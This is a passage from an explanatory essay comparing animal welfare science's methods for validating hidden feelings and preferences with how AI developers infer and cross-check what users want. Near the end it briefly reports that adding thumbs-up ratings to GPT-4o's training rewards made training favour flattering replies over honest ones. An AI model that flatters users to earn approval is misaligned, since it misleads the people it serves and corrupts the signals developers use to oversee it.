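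The developer should look at the system's probabilities as well as its final guess. In the last column of the table, one blunt choice raises the probability from 5% to 17%. The guess is still "gentle", but the system has taken the choice into account. If the probability stayed at 5% after ten blunt choices, the system would be ignoring the user's choices. A system can also respond too much, for example by treating one impatient click as a lasting change of taste.

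A prediction that responds to evidence can still change in the wrong direction. If a system took each cup of tea Tom drank as a sign that he wanted coffee, its predictions would respond to every change in what he drank, so it would pass this test but be wrong about what he wanted every time.

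## Checking an inferred preference against other evidence

If a system took each cup of tea Tom drank as a sign that he wanted coffee, more cups of tea wouldn't correct it. A different kind of evidence might, such as Tom sending the coffee back. Animal scientists also look for different kinds of evidence to check the results of choice and demand tests. They can't compare those results directly with the animal's feelings, so they compare them with other measures, which are uncertain too.

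### Measuring something nobody can see

In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, Browning (2023) contrasts measuring an animal's feelings with easier kinds of measurement. Someone who uses a cheap method to estimate the variety of species in a forest can, with enough time and money, do a full survey and see whether the results agree. Nobody can do this for an animal's feelings, which Browning calls a "hidden" target.

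Browning divides indicators of how an animal feels into causes and effects. Food, company and freedom from disease are causes, because they change how an animal feels. Heart rate, calls and ear position are effects, if feelings do change them. Researchers start with a plausible assumption about one indicator, such as that a goat feels worse when it can see food but can't reach it. They then create that situation and look for a change in an indicator of the other type, such as ear position. They repeat the test with a different assumption, such as that goats dislike being alone. If the same change appears both times, it probably reflects how the goat feels, and researchers can use it to test how goats feel about other things, such as a new pen. Browning illustrates the method with an experiment by Briefer and colleagues that used both situations.

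Seeing the same ear movement in different situations rules out some other explanations. A goat might turn its ears towards a food bucket whatever it feels, but this can't explain the same movement in a goat that is alone with no bucket. Agitation could still explain both. Observing goats during a pleasant but exciting event, such as a companion's return, would help to separate agitation from unhappiness.

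The direction of cause also matters. Giving a lonely goat a companion may change its mood and the position of its ears, but holding its ears in a different position won't improve its mood.

### Circularity and shared faults

Browning (2022), in *Assessing measures of animal welfare*, gives two replies to the objection that checking measures only against other measures is circular. First, when researchers change an animal's conditions and several kinds of measure change together, a change in feeling is the best explanation. Second, even if no measure is certain, researchers can rank them by how well they have done in such tests. The first reply works only if the measures don't share a fault. The second is weaker, because the best measure available may still be poor.

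Suppose each measure correctly shows whether a pen is good or bad for an animal 80% of the time, and researchers start out undecided. The table gives the probability that the pen is good when every measure comes out "good". The last column is calculated as if one study in ten had a fault that makes every measure come out "good" even when the pen is bad, such as testing animals only when they have just eaten.

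| Measures that agree | Separate errors only | Shared fault in 10% of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |

When measures might share a fault, agreement among five is less convincing than agreement among three. Five imperfect measures would seldom all agree without a shared fault, so perfect agreement is partly a sign of one. A single measure without the fault would be worth more than several that have it. In mink, for example, cortisol and heart rate can both rise because the animal is moving more, so agreement between them would add little.

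Expert opinion doesn't solve the problem either. Browning collects several people's estimates of how good or bad farm animals' lives are. For chickens kept for meat, one estimate is +3, and others include −6, −13 and −56. The scales differ, but the estimators also disagreed on whether the birds' lives contain more good than bad. Browning suspects that such figures mostly reflect which kinds of housing the observer likes.

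### Going back to where it happened

In a conditioned place preference test, the animal chooses where to go after the experience is over, so the sight or smell of a reward can't attract it. Ede, von Keyserlingk and Weary (2019) used such a test in *Assessing the affective component of pain, and the efficacy of pain control* to study disbudding, in which farm workers burn off a calf's horn buds with a hot iron. A local anaesthetic dulls the pain at first but wears off within hours.

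The researchers removed one horn bud from each of 31 calves in a pen with one pattern on the walls, and the other bud two days later in a pen with a different pattern. Each calf had a local anaesthetic both times, and one of those times it also had a longer-acting painkiller (meloxicam for 16 calves, ketoprofen for 15). The calves stayed in the pen for six hours each time. The researchers then let each calf wander between the two pens in three sessions over several days.

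Calves given meloxicam spent more time in the pen where they had received it (p = 0.01), while calves given ketoprofen avoided the pen where they had received it (p < 0.001). The ketoprofen calves appear to have preferred no extra painkiller.

The researchers suggest that the timing of the pain explains the result. The body takes about 25 hours to clear half a dose of meloxicam but about 3 hours to clear half a dose of ketoprofen, so the ketoprofen calves were probably in growing pain by the end of their six hours. People's memories of a painful experience depend heavily on how it ended, and calves' memories may too. Consistent with this explanation, other studies found that cortisol rose three to four hours after disbudding in calves given ketoprofen. But the researchers thought of the explanation after seeing the result, and they can't rule out side effects. They propose testing it with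 repeated doses. If they are right, the test measures how a calf remembers the six hours, which may differ from how much pain it felt in total.

A lack of avoidance is also hard to interpret. In *Examining affective structure in chickens*, Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018) tested each of four experiences meant to be unpleasant on 12 hens. The hens learned to avoid places where the researchers had blown air at them or sprayed them with water, but not places where they had seen a robotic snake or heard other hens' alarm calls. They may not have minded the snake, or the robot may have been a poor imitation of a real one.

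### Reading an ambiguous cue

A judgment bias test measures an animal's mood through its expectations. Researchers teach the animal that one cue means a reward and another a punishment, then present a cue in between. An animal that reacts as if a reward is coming counts as optimistic. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, describe the first such test, which Harding and colleagues developed for rats in 2004. Rats learned to press a lever when they heard one tone but not another. Those living in unpredictable conditions, with changes such as damp bedding or a reversed cycle of light and dark, pressed less often at the tones in between. In other experiments, rats became more optimistic after moving to enriched cages. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* reports that rats also became more optimistic after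 people tickled them.

Measuring optimism is a useful check on a choice test because the animal doesn't have to choose between types of housing. If rats choose an enriched cage and also become more optimistic after living in one, two kinds of evidence favor the enriched cage.

The result can have other causes, though. Suppose a rat thinks there is a probability p that an ambiguous tone means food. If food is worth F to the rat and the punishment costs it N, the rat should press when

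p × F > (1 − p) × N

If F and N are equal, the rat presses whenever p is above 50%. If poor housing halves its interest in food, as withdrawn horses lost interest in sugar, it presses only when p is above 67%, so it presses less often even though it expects food just as much as before. Testing it with the original food tone may not reveal the loss of interest, because a rat that is almost certain of food will press in either case. Less frequent pressing may therefore come from reduced interest in food rather than pessimism, though either may be a sign of poor welfare.

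The training can also distort the results. Kahnau and colleagues warn that animals may get used to a mild punishment and then look optimistic, or learn that nothing follows an ambiguous cue. Browning adds that training can itself improve an animal's life, in which case the trained animals no longer represent the others on the farm.

### Taking a resource away or supplying it

Researchers can test whether an animal misses a particular thing, which mood tests don't show, by removing it. When they shut mink out of the pool for a day, the animals' cortisol rose 34%. Researchers can also compare animals that have lived with and without something for longer periods. Kahnau and colleagues cite a study in which deer mice in standard cages developed repetitive movements earlier, and at a higher rate, than deer mice in enriched cages. That supports enrichment in general but doesn't identify which part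 of it mattered.

The choice of measure affects what such studies can find. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents* notes that an animal in minor pain may burrow or run less but keep its normal weight. A researcher who only weighed such an animal would miss the pain.

Researchers can also give animals what they chose and see whether the animals do better. In a study by Freymann and colleagues, mice preferred cages with more bedding, and those that had more had lower levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. But the extra bedding made no apparent difference to how much they fought, groomed, moved around or built nests. The hormone result supports the inferred preference, while the unchanged behaviour neither supports it nor counts much against it.

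This approach can also test whether animals benefit from having a choice, which demand experiments can't do. In *Resource choice during ontogeny enhances both the short- and longer-term welfare*, Holt, Skånberg and colleagues (2024) raised young hens with either one type of litter and one type of perch or four types of each. The total space for litter and perches was the same. After four weeks, the researchers swapped the treatments in half of the pens. They concluded that choice improved the birds' welfare both at the time and later. However, pens with four types also offer more variety and are more likely to include a type that suits the birds, so the benefit may not come from choosing itself.

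### When the measures disagree

*Does Rearing Laying Hens in Aviaries Adversely Affect Long-Term Welfare* compares hens reared in cages with hens reared in aviaries, which give birds more room to move. Both groups were then moved to furnished cages. The behaviour of the aviary-reared hens three weeks after the move suggested that they were coping better, but the figures on deaths suggested the opposite. The researchers note that the aviary-reared hens had already become less alert during those weeks and may have continued to do so, and they call for a longer study.

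Checking whether two measures cover the same period is a good first step, and it helped make sense of the ketoprofen result. But both measures may be right about different things. Birds in aviaries, for example, could be calmer and still die more often. Averaging the results would hide this from a farmer, who might otherwise keep the aviaries and look for the cause of the deaths.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of welfare. Dawkins defines it as being healthy and having what one wants, without mentioning consciousness. *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?* (2022) accepts that leaving consciousness out makes welfare indicators easier to validate, but argues that definitions involving consciousness better capture why welfare matters morally. A healthy hen that has what it wants but feels miserable would have good welfare only under Dawkins's definition.

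Browning and Veit (2023) recommend using varied measures without becoming too attached to any of them. This matters most when people are rewarded for improving a measure, since they may find ways to improve it without helping the animals.

### Combining signals from people

AI developers can also compare different kinds of evidence about what someone wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a general way to combine them by treating each piece of feedback as a choice, even when nobody lists the options. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. The system can then apply the formula from the peanut example to a comparison, a correction and the use of an off switch, and multiply the results.

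Multiplying the odds for each piece of evidence assumes that the errors in the evidence are independent. In the earlier example, each choice of a blunt reply multiplied the odds that a user prefers bluntness by four. If the user also rewrites a gentle reply to make it blunter, and this evidence is equally reliable, the odds rise 16-fold and a 50% estimate becomes 94%. But the user may have been in a hurry that day and wanted shorter replies, in which case the system would have counted the same misunderstanding twice.

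Recent experiments suggest that a second signal helps when it contains information the first lacks. Adding ratings to comparisons helped in some of Fageot and colleagues' simulations. Using agreement between raters improved Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model, but using response times didn't.

A second signal can also do harm, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Adding the scores gives the honest reply 1.2 and the flattering one 1.5, so training favours flattery. A developer who compared the scores instead would notice that the two signals rank the replies differently and could investigate, much as an animal scientist would.

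Training a chatbot to earn thumbs-ups is also a little like holding the goat's ears, because it acts on the sign of satisfaction, which may rise whether or not people are better off. Developers therefore need some measures that they never use in training. They could also test a rating under conditions known to be bad. For instance, they could give a random half of a group of volunteers answers with deliberate errors, see whether that half gives lower ratings, and then tell them about the errors. If the ratings are the same, they don't measure accuracy.

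Researchers can also check a preference inferred from people's behavior against what those people say, as they did for the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked. When clicks and answers disagree, neither is automatically right. A site could let people switch between two feeds, see which one they still use after a month, and ask how they feel about the time they spent on it.

Following people's lives is the closest equivalent to checking a hen's health. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots didn't measurably improve wellbeing, which ratings of individual replies couldn't have shown. But such studies need many people. In that trial, emotional health differed by 0.06 standard deviations between the personal and policy groups. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 4,400 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Measuring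 wellbeing before the trial reduces the number, but follow-up is still better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot than to judging millions of separate replies.

### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, in which case better evidence about preferences won't help. A person's preferences change over time and conflict between situations, so it is unclear which ones a system should serve. People also have values that they can't or won't trade off against each other, which a single score can't represent. And the standard theory of rational choice doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so someone who consistently wants to humiliate a colleague can count as rational.

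Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have AI systems learn reward scores only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Elsewhere, they want each system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of one system trying to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. An AI tutor, for example, might have a duty to help students learn, even when a student would rather just have the answer.

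This would also change what developers ask raters. A student might enjoy getting the answer to a homework problem and still agree that a good tutor wouldn't have given it. Asking the student which reply they prefer can't separate these two judgments.

One objection is that someone still has to find out which standards people would accept, and the evidence is again what people say and do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people can argue about a tutor's duties in public and give reasons, which is harder with a taste in jokes. But an agreement may also reflect who had the most power when people made it, and people may never agree on some subjects.

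Standards also don't fully specify what a particular person wants and needs. A good tutor, for example, still has to infer whether a student learns better from diagrams or examples. The most practical version of the proposal therefore uses standards to limit what a system may do and preferences to guide it within those limits. The system would refuse to help humiliate a colleague, but it would let a poet choose the tone of a critique of their poem.

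### Contesting an inference

Some methods for studying animals' feelings rely on people's reports of their own feelings. Browning describes one proposed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. Researchers would take the drugs that people report make them happier or sadder, give them to animals with similar brain pathways, and see which behaviours change. The method assumes that people's reports are reliable enough to start from.

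A person's reasons can also change the meaning of evidence that a system already has. Suppose a system estimates a 50% chance that a user prefers blunt comments to gentle ones. The user then picks a blunt comment on a poem over a gentle one, and the estimate rises to 80%. If the user explains that the gentle comment was about the wrong poem, the choice is no longer evidence about tone, and the estimate should return to 50%. A system can't make this correction if it treats the explanation as just another vote for or against bluntness.

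People can correct an inference only if they know about it. A chatbot could tell users that it thinks they like blunt criticism and ask whether that is right. A user might answer that they like it for poems but not for business plans, which the chatbot couldn't learn by observing more of their choices about poems. They might also say that they prefer gentle comments but need blunt ones to improve, or that they don't want the chatbot to keep a profile of them at all.

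People may accept a description of their preferences because it sounds plausible or flattering, so developers should check how often people accept false ones. They could show some volunteers a description of a different user as if it were their own, and explain this afterwards. If people accept 90% of true descriptions and 20% of false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a description is right by 4.5. If they accept 80% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

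Objections are worth little if the system ignores them. Developers can check whether the chatbot's replies change after a correction and stay changed in later conversations. They also shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because some users won't notice the description and others won't bother arguing with a machine.
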